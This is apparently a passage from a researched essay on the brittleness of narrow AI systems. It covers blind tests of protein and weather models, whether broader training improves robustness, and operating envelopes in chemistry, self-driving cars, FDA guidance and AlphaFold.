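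For 2026, the organizers deliberately chose areas where deep learning had done badly, including antibodies, RNA, proteins with several shapes, and proteins with few known relatives. According to CASP, 269 groups registered, and the results came out around the conference in Rome at the end of November. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin ranked first for single proteins, for complexes overall, and for immune complexes, the category that includes antibodies. The team ran several prediction programs side by side and selected among their outputs. Ranking first only shows that a method beat its rivals, so the winner on antibodies could still be wrong about many of them. Even average scores would be hard to compare with those from 2024, because the 2026 targets were harder.

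### Hundreds of unpublished Mac1 structures

Mac1 is part of a protein in the virus that causes COVID-19, and a possible target for antiviral drugs. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* tests co-folding on 551 ligands whose structures the team had solved during its drug project but never published. Of these, 489 were clear enough to score. The team told the study's reviewers that it had kept the structures out of the Protein Data Bank during peer review so that no new model could train on them. The researchers who ran the programs knew the structures, but the models had finished training without them.

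AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-2 received the protein's sequence and each ligand's chemical formula. The docking program DOCK3.7 received a laboratory structure of Mac1 bound to an earlier inhibitor.

| Program | Ligand in the right part of the pocket | Pose within 2 ångströms |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 92% | about 70% |
| Chai-1 | 90% | about 70% |
| Boltz-2 | 91% | 53% |
| DOCK3.7 | 80% | 40% |

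One reviewer objected that docking depends heavily on the protein structure it starts from, and that the team had used only one. A better choice might have narrowed the gap. The team replied that it wanted to compare the methods under reasonable conditions, not the best possible ones.

For each ligand, the team used two measures of chemical similarity to find the most similar Mac1 ligand that had been public before training ended. Surprisingly, neither measure correlated meaningfully with AlphaFold 3's error, and the model placed some of the least similar ligands within 1 ångström of the right pose. Boltz-2 did worse than the other two models even though its training data ran later and could have included more Mac1 structures. If success came mainly from memorizing similar ligands, we would expect error to fall as similarity rose and Boltz-2 to do better than the others.

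This is much better than AlphaFold 3's success rate of roughly one in four on the least similar complexes in Runs N' Poses, but the two results are compatible. Up to 326 of the team's other Mac1 ligands were public before the models' training cutoff, so the pocket was familiar. The new ligands also fell into only four main groups, many of them built around the same core. Many of the Mac1 complexes would probably count as familiar if judged by their poses, as in Runs N' Poses. The study is therefore good evidence that co-folding can handle new chemistry in a known pocket, which is a common situation in drug development, but weak evidence about new ways of binding.

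The models often failed to predict changes in the protein's shape. In 19 structures part of Mac1's backbone was twisted, and AlphaFold 3 predicted the twist in four. In 20 others a loop had swung open by about 8 ångströms, and it predicted none of those. It often placed the ligand correctly anyway. The team takes this as a sign that the models have learned typical interactions between ligands and proteins rather than the underlying physics. But contacts between neighboring molecules in the crystal may have caused some of the unusual shapes, and the models had no information about those contacts.

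AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 also tended to make the same mistakes. The correlation between their errors was 0.72, compared with 0.45 for AlphaFold 3 and DOCK3.7. A chemist checking an AlphaFold 3 pose will therefore learn more from docking than from Chai-1.

### Telling binders from non-binders

All the Mac1 ligands bind, but the same team also tested whether the programs could find binders among molecules that mostly don't bind, using three earlier searches of huge chemical libraries. Docking had ranked the molecules in those searches, and laboratories had then tested hundreds of them. The table gives each program's AUC for separating binders from non-binders, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

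| Protein | Molecules tested | Binders | DOCK3.7 | Boltz-2 | AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma-2 receptor | 506 | 201 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| AmpC, a bacterial enzyme | 1,293 | 247 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Dopamine D4 receptor | 541 | 205 | about 0.71 | about 0.71 | 0.46 |

AlphaFold 3, the best model on Mac1 poses, came last on all three proteins and did slightly worse than chance on one. The test used its confidence in the ligand's position as the score, though AlphaFold 3 wasn't trained to use it this way. Boltz-2 has a separate part that predicts binding strength, and it roughly matched docking, which is about 10,000 times faster.

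The team concedes that the comparison may favor docking, since docking had chosen most of the molecules, though each list also included some with mediocre or poor docking scores. It is unclear why AlphaFold 3 did so much worse here than on Mac1. These molecules were less similar to known ligands, but the task was also different. Most of them have no laboratory structures, so the number of wrong poses is unknown.

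### Weather forecasts as blind tests

A forecast is a blind test if the forecaster issues it before the weather happens. The National Hurricane Center's verification of DeepMind's cyclone model was blind in this sense, but in the studies of record heat, researchers scored forecasts for 2020 and 2022 when they knew what had happened.

ECMWF's AI Weather Quest is a public, real-time forecasting contest. Each week, teams submit probabilities for temperature, pressure and rainfall in the third and fourth weeks ahead, and ECMWF scores them once the weather is known. No method is very skillful that far ahead, so it takes many weeks of forecasts to distinguish skill from luck. A contest like this is also a poor way to study record-breaking weather, which may not occur while it is running.

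### What a blind test can miss

A new answer may still closely resemble one in the training data. *Calpha* (2026) tests a language model that predicts protein structures on 200 structures released in early 2025. Looking up the nearest training structure for each protein gives an average TM-score of 0.844, and a score of 0.5 already means roughly the same fold. A model could therefore score well on these proteins without being able to predict unfamiliar structures.

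The unfamiliar targets are the informative ones, but there are few of them. Suppose a model succeeds on 10 of 20 hard targets. The usual 95% range for its true success rate is

$$0.5 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{20}} \approx 0.5 \pm 0.22$$

or 28% to 72%. Halving that margin would take 80 targets. Even a perfect record leaves a lot of room for failure, since a model that fails on 14% of such targets still has about a 5% chance of getting all 20 right. CASP16 had only eight antibody targets and similar complexes. With poor scores on three of them, the true rate of poor scores could be anywhere from about 9% to 76%.

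These ranges assume that the targets are independent, which they often aren't. Of the 228 ligand complexes in CASP16, 189 involve the same enzyme, so the results depend heavily on how the methods handle that enzyme.

The organizers are also limited to structures that laboratories happen to be solving. *Protein Target Highlights in CASP16* reports that 56 groups suggested 103 structures, and 46 of these came from the United States. Molecules that are hard to study with laboratory methods rarely appear, so fully disordered proteins are almost absent. The selection can make a contest harder than everyday use. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* notes that CASP16 had many complexes with unfamiliar interfaces, and that users may often face simpler ones.

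No one chooses the targets to make a particular model fail, either. If a model fails on a type of protein that makes up 1% of what laboratories solve, a round of 101 targets has about a 36% chance of including none of that type. A single failure would look like an ordinary mistake. KataGo's weakness with rings was rarer than that in normal play, and it took an opponent trained to beat KataGo to expose it. Protein researchers could similarly use a search to pick sequences on which a model seems likely to fail, then solve those structures in the laboratory, although each one would cost far more than a game of Go.

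## Whether broader training makes models less brittle

Training KataGo against known attacks gave it little protection against new ones. A different approach is to train a model on much broader data, so that fewer inputs are unfamiliar and cues that work in only one setting no longer help. Broader data can mean more data of the same kind, data from several related domains, or general pretraining on language, code and images. (Pretraining is a first round of training on general data, before a shorter round called fine-tuning adapts the model to a task.) Evidence that one of these three makes models less brittle doesn't show that the others do.

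### Effective robustness

A more accurate model usually does better on unfamiliar inputs too, simply because it is better in general. To separate this from robustness, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, define a model's effective robustness as

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is accuracy on an ordinary test and $\text{acc}_2$ is accuracy on a test with shifted data. $\beta(x)$ is the shifted accuracy that standard models with ordinary accuracy $x$ typically reach. The team found $\beta$ by fitting a straight line to the models' accuracies on a log-odds scale.

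Suppose the shift halves a standard model's odds of being right. A model with 80% ordinary accuracy has odds of 4 to 1, so we expect odds of 2 to 1 on the shifted test, or 67% accuracy. A model with 90% ordinary accuracy has odds of 9 to 1, which would fall to 4.5 to 1, or 82% accuracy.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Expected shifted accuracy | Actual shifted accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
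| A | 80% | 67% | 75% | +8 points |
| B | 90% | 82% | 76% | −6 points |

Model B is still slightly better on the shifted test, so it is the better choice for a user choosing between the two. Effective robustness is more useful for judging whether a training method does more than raise overall accuracy.

The result also depends on which test counts as ordinary, since a test that resembles one model's training data may not resemble another's. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) compares models trained on two image collections and plots their accuracy on shifted data against their accuracy on ordinary test data from each collection.

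### Photographs and drawings

Taori and colleagues tested 204 image classifiers, most trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labeled photographs. Training on anywhere from half to a thirty-second of those photographs changed accuracy but not effective robustness, so more data of the same kind didn't help, at least up to the size of ImageNet. Boltz-2's extra protein structures also didn't help at any given low level of similarity.

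Larger and more varied training sets helped only a little, and not always. In the best case, they reduced the drop in accuracy on a newly collected ImageNet test from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points. One model trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness slightly below zero.

OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021 and trained on 400 million images paired with text from the web, made broad pretraining look much more promising. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports that CLIP models shrank the gap between accuracy on ordinary test data and accuracy on shifted data by up to 75%.

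In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible reasons CLIP was more robust than earlier classifiers. To isolate the effect of language, they recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then trained one model on the captions and another on ordinary labels for the same photographs. The captions made little difference to robustness, and nearly all of CLIP's advantage came from its more diverse training images. Captions helped indirectly by letting developers use varied images that nobody had labeled consistently.

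Diverse training images could help by teaching a model what a dog looks like in general, or by including drawings of dogs like the ones in the test. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) describes removing the training images that most resembled the test images. Performance barely fell, which seemed to favor the first explanation.

But Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, found that the reduced training set still contained more than 10 million drawings, paintings and similar images. They then trained CLIP models from scratch on three sets of about 57 million images each.

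| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on drawings and similar images |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by drawings and similar images | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random images from the web | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The model trained only on photographs was just as good on photographs but less than half as good on drawings. The ratio stayed about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so more photographs would probably not close the gap. Much of CLIP's apparent robustness came from drawings in its training data.

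Data from related domains can still help when the training data doesn't include the test domain. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) varied the mix of training data while keeping the amount about the same. A model trained almost entirely on photographs recognized 19.5% of sketches. Adding clip art, paintings and other styles, but no sketches, raised this to 30.1%. Adding sketches of the tested objects as well raised it to 44.3%. The related styles alone therefore gave about 43% of the improvement achieved when sketches were included.

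The benefit depended on which data Kempf and colleagues added. No mixture of other styles worked for very rough doodles, which have few features in common with the rest. Adding sketches of some objects slightly reduced accuracy on sketches of others, to 28.1%, possibly because the model learned to label every sketch as one of the objects sketched in its training data. When they instead added sketches of objects that weren't among the possible answers, accuracy rose to 36.9%. Similarly, training on strong storms from other oceans helped FourCastNet forecast hurricanes, but training on low-pressure storms from outside the tropics didn't.

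### A weather model trained on many datasets

Aurora is a Microsoft weather model with 1.3 billion parameters. In *A Foundation Model for the Earth System*, Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues (2024) pretrained it on five mixtures of data, each for the same number of steps. The narrowest mixture contained only ERA5. Others added climate simulations covering 1950 to 2014, then forecasts from ECMWF and data from the US forecasting system.

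The broader mixtures cut errors on extreme surface weather by up to 35% compared with ERA5 alone, but helped much less on ordinary weather. The team suggests that simulations contain rare events missing from the historical record. If so, the broader mixtures helped by including examples of such events in training. This is just as useful to a forecaster, but it is weaker evidence that the model learned a more general rule.

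Training on the broadest mixture of datasets often gave worse results than training on ERA5 alone. Some of the datasets were coarse or covered only a few levels of the atmosphere, and the model may have needed more training to make use of so much data.

The 35% figure also needs some caution. It comes from forecasts only six hours ahead and counts only cases where extreme weather occurred, so it excludes false alarms. Bodnar and colleagues checked the forecasts against ECMWF's operational data, which probably favored mixtures that included ECMWF's own forecasts. They think this explains part of the improvement for temperature.

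Aurora matched or beat GraphCast, which was pretrained only on ERA5, on 94% of the quantities and lead times compared. But Aurora has about 35 times as many parameters, so the comparison can't show how much the broader training contributed. In a case study of Storm Ciarán, which hit northwestern Europe in 2023, Aurora was the only one of four AI models to predict the sudden rise in peak winds. This suggests that broader training may help, but it is only one storm, and the team had switched off part of Aurora's fine-tuning to help it predict extremes.

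Record-breaking weather is a harder test. Biegert and colleagues found that Aurora missed 65% of cold records in 2022 and GraphCast missed 70%, while the physics-based HRES missed 49%. Only 22% of Aurora's forecasts of record cold were false alarms, compared with 37% of GraphCast's and 46% of HRES's. Aurora missed slightly more heat records than GraphCast. So Aurora's forecasts of records are more often right, but it still forecasts too few of them. Broader data alone probably can't fix this, because Aurora, like GraphCast, was trained to minimize average error.

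Pretraining has a clearer benefit when data for a task are scarce. On air pollution, the pretrained Aurora did 54% better on average than the same model trained from scratch. But this is weak evidence about brittleness, because the test mostly covered ordinary conditions.

### Orbits without gravity

A model trained on varied examples might predict all of them well without learning the law behind them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* with a transformer trained on simulated planetary orbits. The transformer predicted the planets' paths accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. The team then fine-tuned it on a small number of examples to predict the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. Its force predictions were poor. The formula that best described them looked nothing like Newton's law of gravity and changed from one sample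 of solar systems to another.

They also developed a more general test, which they call an inductive bias probe. In the board game Othello, different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. The team gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned the model on a few labeled sequences, and looked at its answers for new ones. They repeated this with many sets of labels. If $\hat m_D(x)$ is the model's answer for sequence $x$ after fine-tuning on dataset $D$, and $\phi(x)$ is the resulting board, the probe measures

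$$\Pr\big[\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \,\big|\, \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big] \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr\big[\hat m_D(x)\ne\hat m_D(x') \,\big|\, \phi(x)\ne\phi(x')\big]$$

A model that keeps track of the board should give the same answer whenever the board is the same, and should often give different answers for different boards. Both measures are necessary because a model that always answered 0 would get a perfect score on consistency.

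The Othello models tended to group sequences by which moves were legal next, even when the boards differed. That information is enough to predict legal moves, the models' original task, but not to answer other questions about the board. Models that did better on the probe also did better when fine-tuned for new tasks that depend on the board.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the orbit model failed because of its design. The model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started with no information about which bins were next to each other. After 20 billion tokens of training data, its internal map of space was still rough, and gravity is hard to work out without knowing distances. Liu and colleagues used exact coordinates instead, and added noise to the training inputs so that small errors wouldn't build up. Their model then learned to fit ellipses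 to orbits, as Kepler had.

To get from Kepler to Newton, they shortened the stretch of past positions that the model could use. For a small time step $\Delta t$, Newton's law gives a planet's next position approximately as

$$r(t+\Delta t) \approx 2r(t) - r(t-\Delta t) - GM\,\Delta t^2\,\frac{r(t)}{\lVert r(t)\rVert^3}$$

where $r$ is the planet's position relative to the sun and $GM$ measures the strength of the sun's gravity. The two latest positions are therefore enough. With a short history, the model developed an internal representation of forces. With a long one, it went on fitting ellipses.

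This is good evidence that more data of the same kind can be a poor substitute for a better design. But the new test was easier, with one planet and a sun whose gravity never varied. The team also knew beforehand that the law depends only on recent positions. Developers can make a similar assumption about weather, but the equivalent for protein folding is much less obvious.

### General language models

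Language models have the broadest training of all, and chess lets us compare them with specialists. The strongest model tested in *LLM CHESS* (2025), OpenAI's o3 on a low reasoning setting, had a rating of about 758, slightly better than an average player and far below a master. Much stronger models have come out since, so this rating is a poor guide to what general models can do now.

Extra search or specialized training can make language models much better at chess. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites work in which a language model combined with search played at grandmaster level. Search also improved its play in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) had 13 language models play more than 800 games and found that a small model fine-tuned on chess performed nearly as well as much larger reasoning models.

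These results mostly measure ordinary skill, so they aren't direct evidence about brittleness. Comparing how a general model and an equally strong chess engine evaluate fortresses would be more informative. Broad training hasn't removed language models' sensitivity to rewording, even on familiar questions.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that, without explicit safety training, larger language models were not consistently harder to fool either. It tested several model families on classification tasks such as spam detection, using inputs altered to cause mistakes. Larger models needed fewer examples to learn from adversarial training, but more compute to reach the same robustness.

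Attackers also gained more from extra compute than defenders at every model size tested. The trend suggests that defenders could have the advantage with much larger models, but that is an extrapolation. In Go, two networks became more vulnerable to the cyclic adversary as they got stronger, so there is little reason to expect skill alone to solve the problem.

### The comparison that would decide it

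Supporters of broad training argue that varied data keep a model from relying on cues that work in only one setting, so it has to learn more general rules. The sketch experiment supports this argument. Skeptics reply that broader data mainly bring unusual inputs into the training distribution and leave the model just as brittle outside it. The model trained only on photographs supports the skeptics. Both effects are probably real. The difference doesn't matter to many users, but it does matter for inputs that no dataset contains, such as a storm stronger than any on record.

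To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare models that differ only in the breadth of their training and are matched for amount of data, compute and accuracy on ordinary inputs. Neither model could have trained on the kind of input in the test. Mayilvahanan and colleagues matched the amount of data and nearly matched ordinary accuracy, but their broader training sets included drawings. Kempf and colleagues came closer by leaving sketches out, but they tested only fairly small image classifiers. Protein models are harder to compare because ESMFold, which is built on a language model of protein sequences, differs from AlphaFold 3 in too many other ways.

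Weather forecasting may be the best area in which to test this. Researchers could remove strong tropical cyclones from every dataset used to train Aurora, including the simulations, then train one model on the remaining ERA5 data and another on an equally large sample from all the remaining data. They would choose versions of the two models with equal errors on ordinary days and test both on Category 5 hurricanes. If only the broadly trained model forecast the hurricanes, it must have learned something about strong storms from other kinds of weather. If both models underestimated the storms' strength, as FourCastNet did with Hurricane Lee, broader training without examples of strong storms would not have been enough to forecast them.

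## Stating where a tool can be trusted

Until training methods reliably prevent brittleness, developers can limit the harm by telling people where a tool works. An operating envelope is a stated set of conditions in which tests have shown that a tool works and people may rely on it. A complete one has four parts:

1. **Permitted inputs:** the kinds of input that the tool is meant for.
2. **Required accuracy:** how often the tool must be right on those inputs, and by what measure.
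3. **Evidence:** the tests that support the accuracy claim.
4. **Response:** what happens when an input falls outside, such as a refusal, a warning or a handover to a person.

The required accuracy determines how much evidence a developer needs. Suppose a tool passes $n$ independent tests without a failure. A tool with a failure rate of $e$ would do that with probability $(1-e)^n$, so to rule out that rate at the usual 95% level, the developer needs

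$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-e)} \approx \frac{3}{e}$$

To claim with 95% confidence that a tool's failure rate is below 1%, the developer needs 299 tests without a failure. The tests also have to cover the tool's whole operating range, since 299 successes on dry roads are little evidence about snow.

### Applicability domains in chemistry

Chemists have worked with operating envelopes for decades. They use quantitative structure–activity relationship models to predict a compound's properties, such as toxicity, from its structure, and many chemical regulations accept these predictions. The OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004) lists five things that should accompany such a model: a defined property to predict, an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability, measures of how well the model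 fits and predicts, and an explanation of the mechanism where possible.

One common way to define an applicability domain is by distance to the training compounds. Suppose a model predicts how toxic alcohols are to fish, and a chemist trained it on the first six compounds below. The chemist describes each compound by its molecular weight $M$ and its oiliness $P$, which is the logarithm of how much more of it dissolves in an oily liquid than in water. The distance between two compounds is

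$$d = \sqrt{\left(\frac{M_1-M_2}{24}\right)^2 + (P_1-P_2)^2}$$

Dividing by 24 puts the two properties on a similar scale.

| Compound | Molecular weight | Oiliness | Distance to nearest other training compound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methanol | 32 | −0.8 | 0.77 |
| Ethanol | 46 | −0.3 | 0.77 |
| 1-Propanol | 60 | 0.3 | 0.84 |
| 1-Butanol | 74 | 0.9 | 0.84 |
| 1-Pentanol | 88 | 1.5 | 0.77 |
| 1-Hexanol | 102 | 2.0 | 0.77 |
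| Allyl alcohol (new) | 58 | 0.2 | 0.13 |
| 1-Decanol (new) | 158 | 4.6 | 3.5 |

A reasonable rule is to accept a new compound if its distance is no more than 0.84, the largest distance within the training set. Allyl alcohol passes easily because it is almost the same as 1-propanol in weight and oiliness. The model would therefore predict about the same toxicity for both, but allyl alcohol kills fish at concentrations thousands of times lower because enzymes in the body turn it into acrolein, a highly reactive poison. The rule also rejects 1-decanol, even though its toxicity follows the same trend as that of the training compounds.

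Allyl alcohol is dangerous because of a double bond, which neither weight nor oiliness captures. Including the number of double bonds in the distance would fix this case, but the chemist would first have to know that double bonds matter. Knowing the mechanism can help. Simple alcohols harm fish mainly by dissolving in cell membranes, which gives the chemist a reason to exclude compounds that the body turns into something reactive.

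The OECD (2023) later added principles for judging individual predictions. The presentation *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* explains that a valid model can still give an invalid result, and lists the four new checks: the input is correct, the substance is within the applicability domain, the prediction is reliable, and the outcome is fit for its purpose. A prediction for allyl alcohol would pass the first two checks but fail the third.

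But chemists don't agree on how to draw the boundary. Hanser, Barber and colleagues (2016) complain in *Applicability domain* that the variety of methods confuses users and makes it almost impossible to compare the domains of different models. They propose assessing confidence separately for the model, the prediction and the decision.

### Operational design domains in driving

A self-driving car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its developer intends it to drive itself, usually including road types, locations, speeds and weather. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas.

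On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active freeway construction closure near San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective changes. Waymo began gradually resuming freeway rides in late July, but its cars continued to enter construction zones.

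A more detailed list of conditions wouldn't have kept the cars out, because everyone agrees that a closed lane is off limits. The cars had to recognize the closure and respond correctly, and it is unclear which step failed. California wants Waymo to show that its cars can do both.

Poor recognition can undermine an envelope that is otherwise accurate. Suppose a share $u$ of situations lies outside the envelope and the car fails to recognize a share $m$ of those. If its failure rate is $e_{\text{in}}$ inside the envelope and $e_{\text{out}}$ in the unrecognized situations outside it, and it handles the recognized ones safely, its overall failure rate is

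$$(1-u)\,e_{\text{in}} + u\,m\,e_{\text{out}}$$

With invented values of 1% for $u$, 20% for $m$, 0.1% for $e_{\text{in}}$ and 50% for $e_{\text{out}}$, the total is about 0.2%. That is twice the failure rate inside the envelope, even though only one situation in 500 is unrecognized.

Waymo says its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. But it also says the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so a count of injury crashes wouldn't reveal this problem. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher, told Sataua that Waymo's software keeps changing, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles. The evidence for an envelope applies to the version the developer tested.

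The suspension gave Waymo a smaller operating envelope that is much easier to enforce, because a map can show which roads are freeways but may not show a construction closure that began an hour ago. But the new boundary also excludes all the freeway driving that the cars did well. It doesn't solve the problem of recognizing construction closures either, because city streets have them too.

### Context of use in medicine

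The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed judging an AI model by its context of use, meaning its specific role and scope in answering a particular question. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It recommends seven steps:

1. Define the question that the model will help answer.
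2. Define the context of use, including any other evidence that will inform the answer.
3. Assess the risk of relying on the model.
4. Plan how to establish that its outputs are credible for this use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.

The risk in step 3 depends on how much the model influences the decision and how bad a wrong decision would be. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, and a model alone determines which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of staying in the hospital for 24 hours. Both influence and consequence are high, so the risk is high. In the other example, a model checks images of vials to see whether they contain the right volume of a drug. A wrong volume could be serious, but the manufacturer also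 measures a sample from every batch, so the FDA rates the model's influence as low and the overall risk as medium.

The FDA's comparison shows how the same accuracy can be enough for one use but too little for another. If a model falls short at step 7, its developer can collect more data, add safeguards, change the model, narrow its use, or bring in other evidence so that less depends on the model.

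The FDA asks for test data that are independent of the data used in development, for example from a different clinical trial. It also wants developers to explain how well the test data match the intended use. When people will work with the model, the tests should measure how well the person and the model perform together.

These steps are mainly for judging a model for a particular use, while the OECD's newer checks also apply to each prediction. A company running the trial in the first example could add such a check by keeping people in the hospital if they are unlike earlier participants, whatever the model predicts.

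The guidance isn't binding, and it was still a draft in October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026). Henderson notes in *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* that the comment period had closed in April 2025. In January 2026, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency released ten joint principles, also nonbinding, for using AI in drug development. The FDA's commissioner, a strong supporter of AI, has since stepped down, and Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that this and other departures have left the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain.

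The draft also excludes drug discovery, so it does not cover a chemist who uses a predicted protein structure to decide which compounds to make.

### A specimen for a protein predictor

The developer of a protein predictor could still write an operating envelope voluntarily. The example below is for AlphaFold 2 when it is used to predict the backbone of a single protein chain. The last column gives an evidence rating for each line.

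| Part | Specimen wording | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted inputs | Sequences of single, natural protein chains | **Good.** Jumper and colleagues tested 3,144 chains newer than the training data. |
| Permitted inputs | At least 30 related sequences in the alignment | **Good.** Accuracy falls substantially below about 30. |
| Permitted inputs | No proteins that switch folds | **Good that the limit is needed**, since AlphaFold 2 found both shapes for only 8 of 93. **None** that users can recognize unknown fold switchers. |
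| Permitted inputs | No engineered mutants | **Limited.** AlphaFold 2 chose the right fold for 8 of 12 variants of two small domains. |
| Required accuracy | A median backbone error of at most 1.5 ångströms | **Good.** The median was 1.46 on the 3,144 chains, leaving out the worst-fitting 5% of each. |
| Required accuracy | No more than about 10% of residues with a pLDDT above 90 are off by over 2 ångströms | **Fair.** This matches a comparison with 102 X-ray maps, which cover only proteins that form crystals. |
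| Response | Ignore the predicted shape of any region with a pLDDT below 50 | **Partial.** Disordered regions usually score low, but so do some ordered ones. |
| Response | Confirm the structure in a laboratory if the protein is outside the permitted inputs | **None** that users would do this. |

The evidence is strongest for average accuracy on ordinary proteins. But a median error of 1.46 ångströms means half the chains did worse, so a chemist who depends on a particular structure needs more than the median. The evidence is weakest for recognizing an unsuitable protein and for what happens next. A user can exclude proteins known to switch folds but can't tell an undiscovered fold switcher from any other protein.

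A developer cannot reliably detect unfamiliar inputs by requiring high confidence or similarity to the training data.

### Categories that don't match the failures

A model's failures may not follow the categories people naturally use to write an envelope, such as natural proteins, Atlantic hurricanes or adult patients. The alpha version of the human protein BCCIP is a natural protein with many relatives, so it would pass every input check in the specimen that a user could realistically make. AlphaFold still gave it the shape of the beta version.

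The hurricane experiments show that an envelope based on a sensible category can include storms a model fails to forecast or exclude storms it can forecast. For the FourCastNet model trained without strong tropical storms, an envelope defined by air pressure would have included the Category 5 hurricanes it failed to forecast, because its training data contained equally low pressures outside the tropics. For the model trained without strong North Atlantic storms, an envelope defined by ocean would have excluded storms it could forecast fairly well. Grouping strong storms by the physical process that powers them would have worked better, but this became clear only after the experiments.

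Stating where KataGo can be trusted is even harder. Before the cyclic attack was found, nobody would have thought to exclude positions with large rings of stones. Excluding them afterwards would still have left in the positions that the gift attack exploits.

The FDA acknowledges a version of this problem for medical data, warning that a model can learn features that are unique to one group of patients and have little to do with anatomy or disease in general. A list of permitted ages and diagnoses wouldn't necessarily reveal those features.

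The accuracy claim is an average, so it can be true for the whole envelope even if the tool always fails on a small group of inputs inside it. Testing more inputs at random would confirm the claim but might not reveal that group.

Developers can partly address this problem by searching for failures within the range of conditions where they claim a tool is reliable, and reporting how thoroughly they searched. For a Go program, they could report how much computing they used to train opponents to beat it and how often those opponents won. Users would learn much more from this than from a rating based on ordinary games. A longer or different search could still find other weaknesses, so developers would have to revise the claimed range as people discovered new failures.

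### Whether users follow the limits

Even a well-written statement of a tool's limits doesn't help if people ignore it. In 2016, a driver in Florida died when a Tesla running on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, hit a truck crossing the highway. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the driver had relied too much on the system and had used it in ways Tesla had warned against. It also blamed the system's design for allowing this, and recommended that manufacturers add safeguards that restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

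The crash shows that a written limit isn't a dependable safeguard by itself, though one crash can't show how often drivers ignore warnings. Reimer argues that companies would earn more trust by being open about their vehicles' limits, and that this would help passengers judge how far to trust the cars. That is plausible, but people who accept a technology more readily may still use it outside its limits. The FDA's proposal to test people and models together would provide more direct evidence, particularly if the tests included inputs from outside the envelope and measured how often people relied on the output anyway.

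If restrictions are built into a tool, users don't have to remember them. This works well for a limit that software can check easily, such as the number of related sequences in an alignment. For a limit like "no fold-switching proteins", the software would first need a reliable way to identify those proteins.

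## What brittleness means for relying on narrow systems

Confidence scores and stated limits miss some failures, so users of a narrow system still have to decide how far to trust it. That decision also matters for the larger proposal to get most of AI's benefits from tools for particular tasks instead of general AI that acts on its own.

### The case for narrow tools

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that a wide range of AI services could "deliver the value of general-purpose AI" without the risks of agents that modify themselves. Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a part. Separate development systems build and upgrade the services, so each service stays fixed while in use, and developers can test it thoroughly before release. A service can still need broad knowledge for a bounded task, as a good translator may have to know some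 chemistry and history to turn one text into another.

In the essay Keep the Future Human, the physicist Aguirre (2023) argues for closing the "gates" to AI that is autonomous, general and smarter than people. The chapter *Engineering the future* calls the alternative "Tool AI" and predicts that without general AI "we may lose surprisingly little". Biologists and chemists would continue their research with much better tools. Aguirre concedes that cures would take longer, and that narrow systems may have weaknesses that people can exploit.

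Aguirre gives AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, as one example of a capable, narrow and very controllable system. But a controllable system can still be unreliable. The Go program KataGo is vulnerable to cyclic attacks, which make it play badly even though nobody loses control of it.

For systems that act on their own, Aguirre wants a guarantee, meaning a probability that something will happen and a reason to believe it. For a brittle system, that probability means little without an operating envelope, the range of conditions under which it holds. For example, KataGo almost never loses to an amateur in normal play, but an amateur who knows the cyclic attack can beat it repeatedly.

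### When failures rule a tool out

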